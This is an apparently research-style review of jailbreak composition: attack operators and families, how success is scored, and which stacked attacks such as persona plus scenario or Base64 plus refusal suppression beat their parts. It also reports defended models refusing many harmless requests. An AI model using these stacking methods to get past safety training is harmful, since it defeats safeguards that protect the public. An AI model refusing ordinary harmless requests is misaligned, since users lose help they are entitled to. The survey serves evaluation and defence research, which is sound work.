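# Combining jailbreak techniques, and whether defences against one kind of attack protect against others

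## Attack operators, attack families and how success is measured

A jailbreak is a way of wording or encoding a request so that a language model answers what its developers trained it to refuse. Users of ChatGPT began to share such prompts on social media soon after its release in November 2022, and researchers have since catalogued dozens of techniques and automated several. Attackers can also combine techniques, for instance by putting a request into a story and then translating the story. Developers tend to build defences against the attacks they know. Whether such a defence holds against a different attack, or against two known ones at once, depends a good deal on what counts as a single attack, a different attack and a success.

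Models learn to refuse requests late in training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing, much of it from the internet, and the model picks up harmful material in the process. They then usually train it on example answers written by hired workers. In the last stage, called preference learning, people score or rank alternative answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and developers train the model to give the preferred kind of answer more often. For a dangerous request, the preferred answer is a refusal. The model therefore learns to refuse the kinds of request that the preference data cover, but it can often still produce the harmful answer.

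### Operators

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define an attack as a function $\tau$ that takes a request $P$ and returns a new request $P' = \tau(P)$. This definition suits the study of stacked attacks. We call such a function an attack operator. Examples include adding a sentence to the end of a request and rewriting the request in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The function that returns the request unchanged is also an operator, and serves as a baseline.

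An operator's output is also a request, so a second operator can take it as input. This is called composition, written $\tau_2(\tau_1(P))$, and the order of the operators can matter. For example, translating a question into Zulu and then wrapping it in an English story gives an English text with one Zulu sentence, while wrapping it first and then translating gives a story entirely in Zulu. The operators show synergy when the composed attack succeeds more often than each of them does alone.

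Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the operator from the method that produces it. A method may need a model to develop the operator on, and that model need not be the eventual target. An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was found on.

### The main families

An attack family is a group of attacks that work in the same way. As an illustration, a model's developers might have trained it to refuse to give recipes for lemon cake.

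| Family | What the operator does | The cake request afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding and translation | Rewrites the text in a cipher, another script or another language | The question in Morse code, or in Zulu |
| Persona and fiction | Gives the model a character to answer from, or a story to write | A scene in which a pastry chef reads her recipe aloud |
| Persuasion | Adds a reason to comply | The question, with a note that a dietician recommended the cake |
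| Decomposition | Splits the request into parts that look harmless one by one | Separate questions about flour, fat and oven temperature |
| Multi-turn escalation | Spreads the request over a conversation that moves closer step by step | A chat about citrus desserts, then about one bakery, then about its cake |
| Many examples | Puts invented exchanges before the request in which an assistant complied | Twenty recipe questions with full answers, then the cake question |
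| Optimised suffixes | Appends a string that a search program found | The question, followed by apparent gibberish |

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) includes examples of these attacks in its benchmark. The translation attack tries Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and keeps the best of the four results. The many-examples attack prepends twenty question-and-answer pairs. The suffix attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts from a string of twenty tokens (the word fragments a model takes as input) and swaps tokens over 250 steps, using the model's gradients to pick swaps that make a compliant answer more likely.

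Multi-turn escalation fits the definition of an operator least well, since a later message usually depends on how the model replied to an earlier one. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) does not treat it as a family. The researchers collected 1,364 adversarial conversations, mostly in Italian, with about three attacking messages each, and labelled the techniques within each conversation. Their seven families include some that the table groups under others, such as privilege escalation, where the prompt claims the model is running in a developer mode without restrictions.

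### Two ways that safety training fails

Why should any of this work? Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two failure modes that most later work has taken over.

The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. In prefix injection, the prompt tells the model to open its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model has learned to follow harmless instructions like this one, and a refusal is unlikely to follow such an opening. This attack got on-topic answers from GPT-4 to 22% of 32 harmful requests. When Wei and colleagues changed the opening phrase to "Hello!", the figure fell to 6%. A related attack forbids the words models usually use to refuse. It worked on 25% of the requests, and on none when Wei and colleagues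 inverted the rules to encourage apologies.

Mismatched generalisation, the other failure mode, occurs when safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the model can handle. GPT-4 learned to read Base64 from its general training text, but its safety training probably included few or no examples of refusing requests written in Base64. The Base64 attack succeeded on 34% of the requests against GPT-4 and on 3% against the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was less vulnerable because it mostly failed to understand the question.

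These models date from early 2023, so the percentages are no guide to current systems. The explanation is less certain than its popularity suggests. Wei and colleagues had no access to the commercial models' training data and describe their evidence for it as indirect. The altered prompts show that the specific wording matters, but not why.

Peláez-González and colleagues redefine the scheme's categories in terms of training data. Competing objectives correspond to regions where helpful and harmful answers overlap in the preference data, and mismatched generalisation to the parts of the general training text that the preference data don't cover. They add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for regions of harmful content where the preference data contain too few examples, so that small changes to the input lead the model to answer. The difference between no examples and too few is presumably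 one of degree. A fourth category covers "mixed" attacks, which exploit at least two of these weaknesses.

### Where one family ends and another begins

The table above sorts attacks mostly by the form of the prompt. Sorting by failure mode gives larger groups. Base64, Morse code and translation into Zulu, for example, form one family because they all exploit inputs that safety training did not cover. Attacks can also be sorted by the attacker's access. A white-box attacker can see the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send prompts and read replies. Suffixes are hard to classify this way because the search for one may need gradients, but the finished string can be pasted into any chat window.

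The choice matters because of the held-out family test, in which researchers build a defence without one attack family and then test it on that family. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), a study of detectors for AI agents, compares this test with an ordinary random split. In the random split, every attack mechanism appears in both the training and the test data, so the score reflects how well a detector fits the collection. In the held-out test, one of seven families is missing from training. The study also holds out the harmless sessions from the same machines, presumably so that a detector cannot score well by recognising the machine.

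How unfamiliar a held-out attack type is in such a test depends on how the types are defined. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, held out five types of prompt one at a time. Three of the five belonged to the same parent group, privilege escalation, so when one was held out, the other two stayed in the training data. Their classifier caught nearly all prompts of those three types but missed more of the appeals to ethics, the type least like the rest. Holding out the whole parent group would have made the test harder. A classifier had also assigned many of the type labels, with accuracy somewhat above 80%, so some prompts of a held-out type may have stayed in the training data under another label.

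Other studies group attacks by the tool that wrote the prompt. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) holds out ten "sources" one at a time, including GCG, a collection of human-written jailbreaks, PAIR (in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies) and even the direct request with no attack applied. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) evaluates detectors on twelve families, but three of them are the same persuasion technique with paraphrases written by different language models. A detector trained on two of those three has already seen attacks much like the third. Stacked attacks add to the problem, because if the training data contain a persona prompt in Base64, holding out the plain Base64 prompts does not make Base64 unseen.

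### Scoring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. For $n$ requests, a target model $L$ and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure,

$$\text{ASR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i)),\, P_i\big).$$

The judge compares the answer with the original request $P_i$, which matters when an operator has garbled the question. Wei and colleagues labelled outcomes "unclear" when, for example, a model explained bath bombs in response to a request about a bomb. They did not grade the quality of on-topic answers.

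Early studies used a crude program that looked for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a success (Mu, 2026, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*). Later studies used trained classifiers and language models that grade answers, often against a written rubric. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. For the translation attack of Nguyen and colleagues, phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0% over three models, while a rubric judge gave 2.7%. When the researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

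Better judges still disagree. Mu ran six common ones on the same human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, which breaks a request into weighted sub-questions, matched the human labels 92.3% of the time on one dataset and 95.2% on another. JADES and the first dataset come from the same group, so its lead on the second, which comes from a rival group's paper, *JailMeter* (2026), is more convincing. *JailMeter* counts an attack as successful only if the answer shows an understanding of the harmful intent and is complete. By that standard, about 47% of the successes that the HarmBench method reported on its test set were false. Judges also sometimes refuse to grade. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that its grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, all of them substantive, and that counting these as failed attacks would have understated success by 7 to 9 percentage points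 per defence.

Errors of this kind do not cancel out in a comparison. If the true success probability is $\alpha$, and the judge flags a share TPR of real successes and a share FPR of failures, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected score is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two models have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the expected scores are 46% and 60%. The scores differ because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each model. The same can happen with two attacks on one model. The judge may record more false successes for an attack that leaves the model rambling than for an attack in plain prose, and a stacked attack may well differ from its parts in this way.

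Measured success depends on the number of attempts as much as on the judge. Many studies count a request as broken if any of $K$ attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$, so an attack that works 1% of the time reaches about 60% after 90 tries. Repeated attempts can succeed even without an attack operator. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, an open model from 2023. Their rubric judge found no successes with one answer per request, but with 100 answers per request it found at least one success for half of the requests. An informal reading by hand put that share at about 42%.

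Several different attacks can share a budget as well. The union success rate is the share of requests that at least one attack in a set $T$ breaks:

$$\text{Union}(T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\tau \in T} J\big(L(\tau(P_i)),\, P_i\big).$$

The success rate of a union of attacks, which counts a request as broken if any attack in the set succeeds, can never fall below the rate of the best attack in the set. Wei and colleagues computed it over 28 attacks and got 100% on their 32 requests for both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The best single attacks, themselves combinations of simpler ones, reached 94% and 84%. A union of separate attempts differs from a composition, which applies all its operators in one attempt.

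Wei and colleagues call their union an "adaptive" attack because an attacker could pick whichever prompt works. In security research, the term usually means an attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Tehabsim and colleagues test only published prompts, written by people who never saw the detectors, and say that an attacker who optimises against a detector is a stronger threat. A low success rate for a fixed list of old attacks is therefore not an upper bound on how often a determined attacker could succeed.

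### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the success rate should be reported alongside the share of harmless requests that the defended model refuses. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, but it also refused a harmless control question placed in the same role-play prompts. It had apparently learned to refuse the role-play format regardless of the request.

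In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) combined SAGE, a defence that wraps the user's message in a safety template, with an irrelevant image attached to each prompt. On three Gemini models, this combination reduced the success rate of encoded attacks to close to zero. However, the models also refused between 76% and 100% of harmless requests, compared with 11% to 22% for the undefended models.

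The two figures need different judges. *DoubtProbe* (2026) uses one to decide whether an answer is harmful and another to decide whether a harmless question got useful information. The refusal rate also depends on which harmless requests are tested. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences that refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding tasks. On XSTest, a set of innocent questions that resemble dangerous ones (how to kill a Python process, for example), one of these defences raised the refusal rate from 12% to about 21%, and another raised it to about 28%.

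Detectors that block suspicious prompts have the same problem with real users. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. At that threshold, it flagged 12% to 27% of prompts that people had sent to a chatbot, depending on which model's activations it read.

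## Why testers stack transformations such as persona and decomposition

A model may refuse a request written in Base64, and refuse it when the prompt gives the model a character to play, but answer when an attacker does both at once. Testers stack transformations to find such cases before attackers do. They can't check every combination, because the number grows quickly. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried every ordered pair of twelve transformations, which came to 132 attacks. Developers can't train a model on every combination either, so they have to hope that resistance to single transformations carries over to combinations.

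Testing transformations one at a time can make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose a model has two safeguards, either of which can stop a harmful request. If each transformation gets past only one safeguard, each will fail on its own, and a tester who tries them separately will conclude that the model is robust. A combination that gets past both safeguards will succeed. Stacking two transformations should add little if they exploit the same weakness, so the case for testing combinations depends on whether transformations exploit different weaknesses.

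### Persona with decomposition

Persona and decomposition look like a promising pair for this reason. In the lemon-cake example, the model might play a pastry chef writing a textbook and answer the questions about flour, fat and oven temperature one at a time. The persona changes the apparent purpose of the request but can leave the request itself visible, while decomposition hides the intent by splitting the request into parts.

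A persona works against the model's learned tendency to refuse what it recognises as harmful. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) looked for this effect inside several open models. The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured the average difference between the model's internal states for the two. They then put both requests into the same role-play prompt and measured again. In the later layers of three models, where role-play had turned a refusal into an answer, the difference kept 75% to 80% of its original strength at the request itself, but only 9% to 14% at the last few tokens before the answer. When the model still refused despite the role-play, the difference kept 26% to 30% of its strength at those last tokens.

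So the models apparently still detect that the request is harmful, but this has less influence on how the answer starts. Chowdhury and colleagues also restored refusals by editing the internal states at those last tokens, though some similar edits made the models refuse harmless requests too. The persona may not be responsible for all of the change, because the role-play prompts also contained a scenario and output instructions. For two of the three models, the comparison also removed a system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation).

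Decomposition makes an earlier step harder, that of recognising the harm. A filter that checks one message at a time receives only a harmless-looking question, such as one about flour. Giarrusso and colleagues describe the same problem in long conversations, where each turn looks harmless and the intent becomes explicit only late. To catch this, a safeguard has to judge the whole conversation, or several conversations if the attacker opens a new one for each part. Some attacks put all the fragments into one prompt and ask the model to recombine them. The model then has the whole request, but in a form that doesn't look like the requests it learned to refuse.

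Results from 2023 suggest that vulnerability to personas and vulnerability to decomposition are distinct. In one attack, Wei and colleagues used GPT-4 to pick out the sensitive phrases in a request, then presented them in fragments, which is decomposition on a small scale. The attack succeeded on 59% of their 32 requests against Claude v1.3, which resisted every role-play attack. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, a public role-play prompt called AIM succeeded on 97% of requests, while the splitting attack did not work. However, Wei and colleagues attributed that failure to the model's inability to follow complex prompts, so it reflects the model's ability more than its safety training.

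Even if persona and decomposition exploit different weaknesses, combining them may not work better than using one alone. If every question looks harmless, the model will answer without the pastry chef persona, so the persona adds nothing. It could even hurt by linking questions that would otherwise have looked unrelated. The persona seems more likely to help when the individual questions are still a little suspicious, or at the end, when the attacker reveals the intent by asking the model to assemble the answers.

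These are guesses, because we found no study that isolates this exact pair. Chowdhury and colleagues vary the persona but do not test decomposition. Bugnot and colleagues include role-play among their twelve operators, but not decomposition. Giarrusso and colleagues have labels for both techniques but do not single out this combination for discussion. The evidence for stacking therefore has to come from other combinations.

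### Combinations and their parts

Wei and colleagues built their combinations in steps, starting with a single prompt that used prefix injection, refusal suppression (the rule against the usual words of refusal) and Base64. This succeeded on 56% of the 32 requests against GPT-4. Adding a demand about style, such as avoiding long words, raised the rate to 69%, and adding a request for website content and some formatting rules raised it to 94%. Against Claude v1.3 the three versions reached 66%, 84% and 81%, so the last addition gained nothing there. The researchers also tested the largest combination on 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks, and it succeeded on 93% against GPT-4 and 87% against Claude v1.3. Like the splitting attack, it failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

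Even an attack that seems simple can combine techniques. The Base64 attack encodes the request and asks for an encoded answer. Against GPT-4, encoding only the request worked 9% of the time, only asking for an encoded answer worked 6%, and doing both worked 34%.

In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) started with 35 descriptions of characters from novels and films. In each of 40 rounds, a language model merged some descriptions and reworded others, and the researchers kept the 35 that led to the fewest refusals. They put the best persona into the system prompt and tested it on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. On GPT-4o, it cut refusals from 99.2% to 0.8%, but the success rate only rose from 3.7% to 4.4% because the model avoided the question instead of refusing. The persona resembles the hypothetical operator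 that gets past one safeguard and fails at the next.

The persona worked much better in combination with other attacks than alone. PAP, an attack that rewrites a request with persuasive arguments, succeeded on 54.6% of the requests by itself and on 71.2% with the persona. But when Zhang and colleagues added the persona to GPTFuzzer, a tool that mutates human-written jailbreak templates, its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 43.1% to 40.7%. For this comparison they used a second test set, TrustLLM, whose 1,200 prompts are already jailbreaks.

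Zhang and colleagues also bred a persona for GPT-4o-mini by selecting for successful attacks rather than for few refusals. By itself, this persona had a success rate of 45.1% on TrustLLM, compared with 28.8% for the one selected for few refusals. With PAP added, it fell to 43.7%, slightly below PAP alone at 44.1%, while the other persona rose to 53.3%. They suggest that the persona selected for successful attacks had become too specialised to combine well with a second attack. They tested only one persona of each kind on one model, so the result could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that attacks combine well when they act on different weaknesses.

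Chowdhury and colleagues ran the best-controlled test. They divided role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer, then tested all eight combinations of these parts. They used 457 harmful requests, four versions of the prompt and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The bare requests got harmful answers 13.9% of the time, and the full prompt got them 80.2% of the time. A tester who tried only the persona would have thought it nearly useless, because adding it to the bare request raised the rate by only 3.7 percentage points. Adding it to the scenario raised the rate by 31.2 points, adding it to the closing instructions by 24.5, and adding it to both by 14.4.

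### Would separate attempts do as well?

A combined attack may have a higher success rate than each of its parts and still be no better than trying the parts one after another. The studies do not report the share of requests on which at least one part succeeded, but that share cannot exceed the sum of the parts' separate success rates, and it equals the sum only if no two parts succeed on the same request. A combination whose success rate exceeds the sum must therefore have succeeded on some requests where every part failed, while one with a lower rate may or may not have done so.

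The sums in this table are arithmetic on the published rates.

| Combination | Target | Parts alone | Sum | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection, refusal suppression, Base64 (Wei and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 22%, 25%, 34% | 81% | 56% |
| The same | Claude v1.3 | 0%, 16%, 38% | 54% | 66% |
| Persona, PAP (Zhang and colleagues, AdvBench) | GPT-4o | 4.4%, 54.6% | 59.0% | 71.2% |
| Persona, GPTFuzzer (Zhang and colleagues, AdvBench) | GPT-4o | 4.4%, 10.4% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
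| Persona, scenario (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Three open models | 17.7%, 19.3% | 37.0% | 50.5% |
| Persona, closing instructions (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Three open models | 17.7%, 26.4% | 44.1% | 50.9% |

Four of the six combinations exceed the sum of the single rates, so separate attempts cannot account for the gain in those four. The result on Claude v1.3 amounts to only about four requests out of 32. Zhang and colleagues tested eight combinations on AdvBench across GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and seven exceed the sum. None does on TrustLLM, where the single rates are higher and their sum is too high a ceiling to settle the question.

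All three studies gave the combined attack the same number of tries as its parts when they measured success. Zhang and colleagues scored only the first reply, and the other two used settings that make the model's output nearly deterministic. However, finding the winning persona took a search over about 400 new candidates, each tried on 200 requests. These were separate from the test requests, so the persona had not simply been fitted to the test. But an attacker could perhaps have spent the same effort improving PAP instead.

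There are also doubts about what the judges counted as a success. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the harm in each answer from 1 to 5 and decide whether the attack had succeeded. When they added the persona to PAP on GPT-4o, the success rate rose by almost 17 percentage points, but the average harm rating fell from 3.30 to 3.14. Chowdhury and colleagues also used language models as judges, without an independent human audit of the labels.

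### One strong part, or a longer prompt

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) makes the strongest claim for stacking. The researchers attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with "compound jailbreaks", which combine techniques the model is supposed to resist individually. They asked for a table that contrasts good and bad answers, gave the model an expert persona, and asked it to rate its own confidence in a set format. They report that the success rate rose from 14.3% with individual methods to 71.4% with all three.

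Shida and colleagues' breakdown supports this claim less than the headline figures suggest. They used 70 prompts, ten for each of seven kinds of harm, but the rates in the breakdown count kinds of harm rather than prompts.

| Parts used | Kinds of harm with a successful attack |
|---|---|
| Contrasting table | 1 of 7 |
| Contrasting table, persona | 2 of 7 |
| Persona, self-rating | 3 of 7 |
| Contrasting table, self-rating | 5 of 7 |
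| All three | 5 of 7 |

The researchers do not state how many of the ten prompts had to succeed for a kind of harm to count. The persona added nothing to the best pair. More importantly, they tested neither the persona nor the self-rating alone. Their figure for "individual methods" is the result for the contrasting table, and the self-rating alone could account for most of the effect. They list success rates of 10% to 20% for personas in general, but these rates do not come from testing their own persona on the same prompts.

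Shida and colleagues suggest that the extra tasks overload the model, using up reasoning that it would otherwise apply to safety. They did not measure the model's reasoning to check this. They argue that safety training fails to generalise to combinations. That may well be true, but a model with one unpatched weakness would produce the same results.

Length could matter too, because each added part makes the prompt longer, and a longer prompt might weaken refusals whatever it contains. Shida and colleagues describe no control for this. Chowdhury and colleagues kept the wording and order of the remaining parts fixed, but removing a part still shortened the prompt. Their results do count against the simplest version of the objection, because the persona adds the same words to a bare request as to a scenario, yet its effect was 3.7 points with the bare request and 31.2 with the scenario. Refusals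 might still collapse once a prompt passes a certain length, which would produce a similar pattern.

The personas tested by Zhang and colleagues offer a partial check. Even with the best of their 35 starting personas, GPT-4o refused 93.7% of the AdvBench requests, so adding a character description is not enough. A proper control would replace each missing part with neutral text of the same length. Wei and colleagues used a control of this kind when they tested refusal suppression against inverted rules, but only for that one operator. None of these studies reports an equivalent test for a combination.

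### What people do when they attack a model

Testers also stack transformations because attackers do. Wei and colleagues describe AIM, a public prompt that often succeeded on GPT-3.5 Turbo, as a combination of techniques. The well-known "Do Anything Now" prompts also mix a fictional frame with instructions that conflict with the model's safety rules.

Giarrusso and colleagues collected 1,364 conversations in which 48 master's students in Rome attacked Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Each student had a two-hour session, and the nine tasks ranged from eliciting gender bias to extracting a hidden word. Only 185 conversations succeeded. Most conversations carried more than one technique label, and role-play was the most common component of combined attacks, with 331 occurrences. In 240 of these, the students asked the model to act as a different AI. The participants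 were students rather than criminals, and they may have copied prompts that were already well known, but they could combine techniques freely instead of using a fixed list of pairs.

It is less clear whether combining techniques helped the students. The most effective pair, prefix injection with objective juxtaposition (setting a legitimate goal beside a harmful one), succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations, or 30%. Combined attacks that included prefix injection succeeded 31.1% of the time overall, so there is no sign that adding objective juxtaposition in particular improved it. "Do Anything Now" prompts succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations, compared with 7 of 110 where the students used no technique.

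These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of stacking, because the students chose their own techniques. The tasks also differed a lot in difficulty, and one had a success rate of 48%. If the students mostly added a second technique after a simpler attack had failed, the combined attacks would have faced the harder cases, and their success rates would understate what stacking can do.

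## When two transformations reinforce or cancel each other, and what they cost the answer

Whereas the students in Rome chose their own combinations, Bugnot and colleagues tested all 132 ordered pairs of their twelve operators on the 520 requests in AdvBench. They sent the resulting prompts to DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, which were all old by the time the study appeared in May 2026. The researchers wanted models that refuse plain harmful requests but still let some weak attacks through, because otherwise there would be no interaction to measure.

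Each operator in the study is a language model with instructions to rewrite the text it receives, for example as a story. An answer counted as a success only if it was unsafe and also did what the original request asked. GPT-4o-mini judged safety, and on a separate set of human-labelled answers it agreed with the labels 94.35% of the time. By this standard, most of the operators are weak on their own:

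| Operator | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| Gaslighting (false claims, such as that the request is ethical) | 16.3% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Cognitive hacking (a fallacious argument for complying) | 14.4% | 12.2% | 13.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 12.9% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Role-play | 8.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Many examples | 7.7% | 19.2% | 2.8% |
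| Forced completion (an unfinished harmful text to continue) | 6.7% | 15.5% | 1.7% |
| Translation | 6.2% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
| Encryption | 4.0% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Paraphrasing | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Prompt injection (an order to ignore earlier instructions) | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Obfuscation (stray symbols inside words) | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

### Which changes survive a second rewrite

A second rewrite can wipe out the first. If one operator translates a request into Zulu and the next paraphrases it in English, the target model receives an ordinary paraphrase, and the pair is really a single attack. Bugnot and colleagues therefore checked every final prompt $P'' = \tau_2(\tau_1(P))$ for completeness:

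$$\text{Complete}(P'') = \text{pers}_1(P'') \wedge \text{pers}_2(P'').$$

Here $\text{pers}_i$ is true if a classifier still finds operator $i$'s change in the prompt. These classifiers are also language models. The researchers labelled 266 prompts by hand, apparently all derived from one harmful request, and the classifiers' labels matched theirs 91.67% of the time on average. Completeness depends on two of these labels, so if the errors are independent, both are right for about 84% of prompts.

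Gaslighting combined well with other operators. It puts false claims around a request and leaves the rest readable, and on average both changes survived in about 420 of the 520 prompts. When obfuscation came first, most pairs produced no prompts with both changes intact. Encryption followed by paraphrasing also tended to fail. This is to be expected, because a model has to read a request before it can write a story around it. If the text is full of stray symbols, the model may tidy it up, which undoes the obfuscation, or it may fail to write the story.

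Some of this cancelling happens because the second operator in Bugnot and colleagues' pairs rewrites everything it receives. An attacker can avoid this by encoding only the question and pasting it into a readable template that contains the persona and the instructions, so no language model has to rewrite the encoded text. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 19 of their 28 attacks this way in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. Encoding first is therefore a bad idea in an automatic chain of rewrites, but not in general.

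An attack can fail even when both transformations remain intact in the prompt. Bugnot and colleagues combined prompt injection with obfuscation, translation, encryption and paraphrasing. Both transformations remained intact in an average of 338 prompts, and the average success rate on those prompts was 0.76%.

### Which pairs beat their better part

Bugnot and colleagues call a pair valid if it has a higher success rate than either of its operators alone. For the final count they applied this test only to the set $C$ of requests for which both changes survived:

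$$\text{ASR}(\tau_2 \circ \tau_1 \mid C) > \max\big(\text{ASR}(\tau_1),\ \text{ASR}(\tau_2)\big),$$

where $\tau_1$ acts first. They also dropped every pair with fewer complete prompts than the median pair, which for DeepSeek meant fewer than 134. Depending on the model, between 5% and 14% of the ordered pairs passed both tests, or roughly 7 to 18 pairs out of 132.

These percentages slightly understate how well stacking worked, because Bugnot and colleagues divide by all 132 pairs, including the roughly half that the filter had already removed. Among the remaining pairs, the share that beat both parts was about twice as high but still a minority, somewhere between 10% and 28%.

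They also report that no pair outperformed its individual techniques on all three models. For instance, adding many examples after gaslighting, cognitive hacking or translation worked on DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not on GPT-4 Turbo. So an attacker who finds a pair that works on one model can't assume it will work on another.

When a weak operator is followed by fiction, the pair can look synergistic even though it does worse than fiction alone. On GPT-4 Turbo, gaslighting alone succeeds on 9.8% of requests and fiction alone on 46.6%. If gaslighting followed by fiction succeeded on 40%, the pair would beat gaslighting by about 30 points, but the attacker would still do better with fiction alone. Bugnot and colleagues found this pattern in several pairs that end with fiction. Putting fiction first generally lowered the success rate further.

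One table in the study doesn't fit this account well. It lists the pairs that start with gaslighting and marks gaslighting followed by fiction as a gain on all three models. If the gain is over both operators, the table contradicts the finding that no pair gains on every model. The marks probably compare the pair with gaslighting only, although the caption refers to the "individual baselines" in the plural.

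The other passage is in the discussion, where Bugnot and colleagues give fiction followed by gaslighting as an example of a synergistic pair. Their results section, however, says that pairs starting with fiction generally do worse than fiction alone. This pair could be an exception, but they give no success rate to show that it is one. Until someone checks the underlying numbers, it's safer to rely on the results section.

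### How much the comparison can show

A more serious problem with the design is that a pair's success rate comes only from requests for which both changes survived, while the single operators' rates come from all 520. These may be different kinds of request. For example, fiction succeeds on 46.6% of all requests against GPT-4 Turbo, but it might succeed on 60% of those for which a second change also survived, perhaps because they are milder. A pair that succeeded on 50% of those requests would then seem to beat fiction by about 3 points when it actually did 10 points worse. The bias could also go the other way and hide real gains. Recomputing the single operators' rates on the same requests would settle this and should not require new attacks.

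The test also does not account for chance. With 134 prompts and a success rate near 14%, random variation alone moves the result by about 3 points in either direction. The threshold is also very low for the weakest operators. Prompt injection and obfuscation each succeed on 0.4% of requests against DeepSeek, so a single success in 134 prompts (0.7%) would make the pair valid, whereas a pair that includes fiction has to exceed 63.1%.

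This strengthens the main finding. If stacking had no effect, each pair would have the same true success rate as its better operator, and its measured rate would be higher than that operator's about half the time, leaving aside operators that hardly ever succeed. Only 10% to 28% of the filtered pairs had a higher rate. The typical pair was therefore probably worse than its better operator, unless the difference in requests is large enough to explain the shortfall. Individual pairs that passed are harder to judge, because some of them may have been lucky.

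Beating the better operator is a low bar in any case. Take two attacks that each break 20% of requests. If $p_{12}$ is the share that both of them break, trying them one after the other breaks

$$p_1 + p_2 - p_{12}.$$

The result depends entirely on how much the two sets of broken requests overlap:

| Overlap | Broken by both | Broken by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Nested: both attacks break the same requests | 20% | 20% |
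| Independent | 4% | 36% |
| Disjoint: no request is broken by both | 0% | 40% |

A composed attack with a 25% success rate would be valid in all three cases, but it beats separate attempts only in the nested case. In the other two, an attacker who can make two attempts should use the attacks separately.

Real attacks probably fall between nested and independent, since almost any attack works on some requests. For variants of one attack, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes reporting the gap between the union success rate and the best variant's rate. In the example above, this gap would be 0, 16 or 20 percentage points, depending on how much the attacks overlap.

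The same arithmetic applies to the pairs that Bugnot and colleagues tested. Gaslighting and cognitive hacking succeed on 9.8% and 13.9% of requests against GPT-4 Turbo, so a pair of them is valid if it succeeds on more than 13.9%. Trying both separately on each request would succeed on 22.3% of requests if their successes were independent, and 23.7% if they never succeeded on the same request. A valid pair could easily fall short of that, but it might still be useful to an attacker whose account is at risk after every failed attempt.

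*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports attacks on SAGE, the defence that wraps the user's message in a safety template. Encoding the request as code raised the number of harmful behaviours that got through from 7 to 67, and varying the prompt as well raised it to 74. Encoding accounts for nearly all of that increase. The further gain from varying the prompt may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2 to a gain of 16, and the paper does not treat it as an effect.

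### A stricter test for synergy

A better test asks whether one part adds more when the other is present than when it is absent. The role-play experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, which covered every combination of its three parts, allows this. If $h$ is the share of harmful answers, $S$ the scenario and $U$ the closing instructions, the interaction is

$$I = [h(SU) - h(U)] - [h(S) - h(\text{bare})].$$

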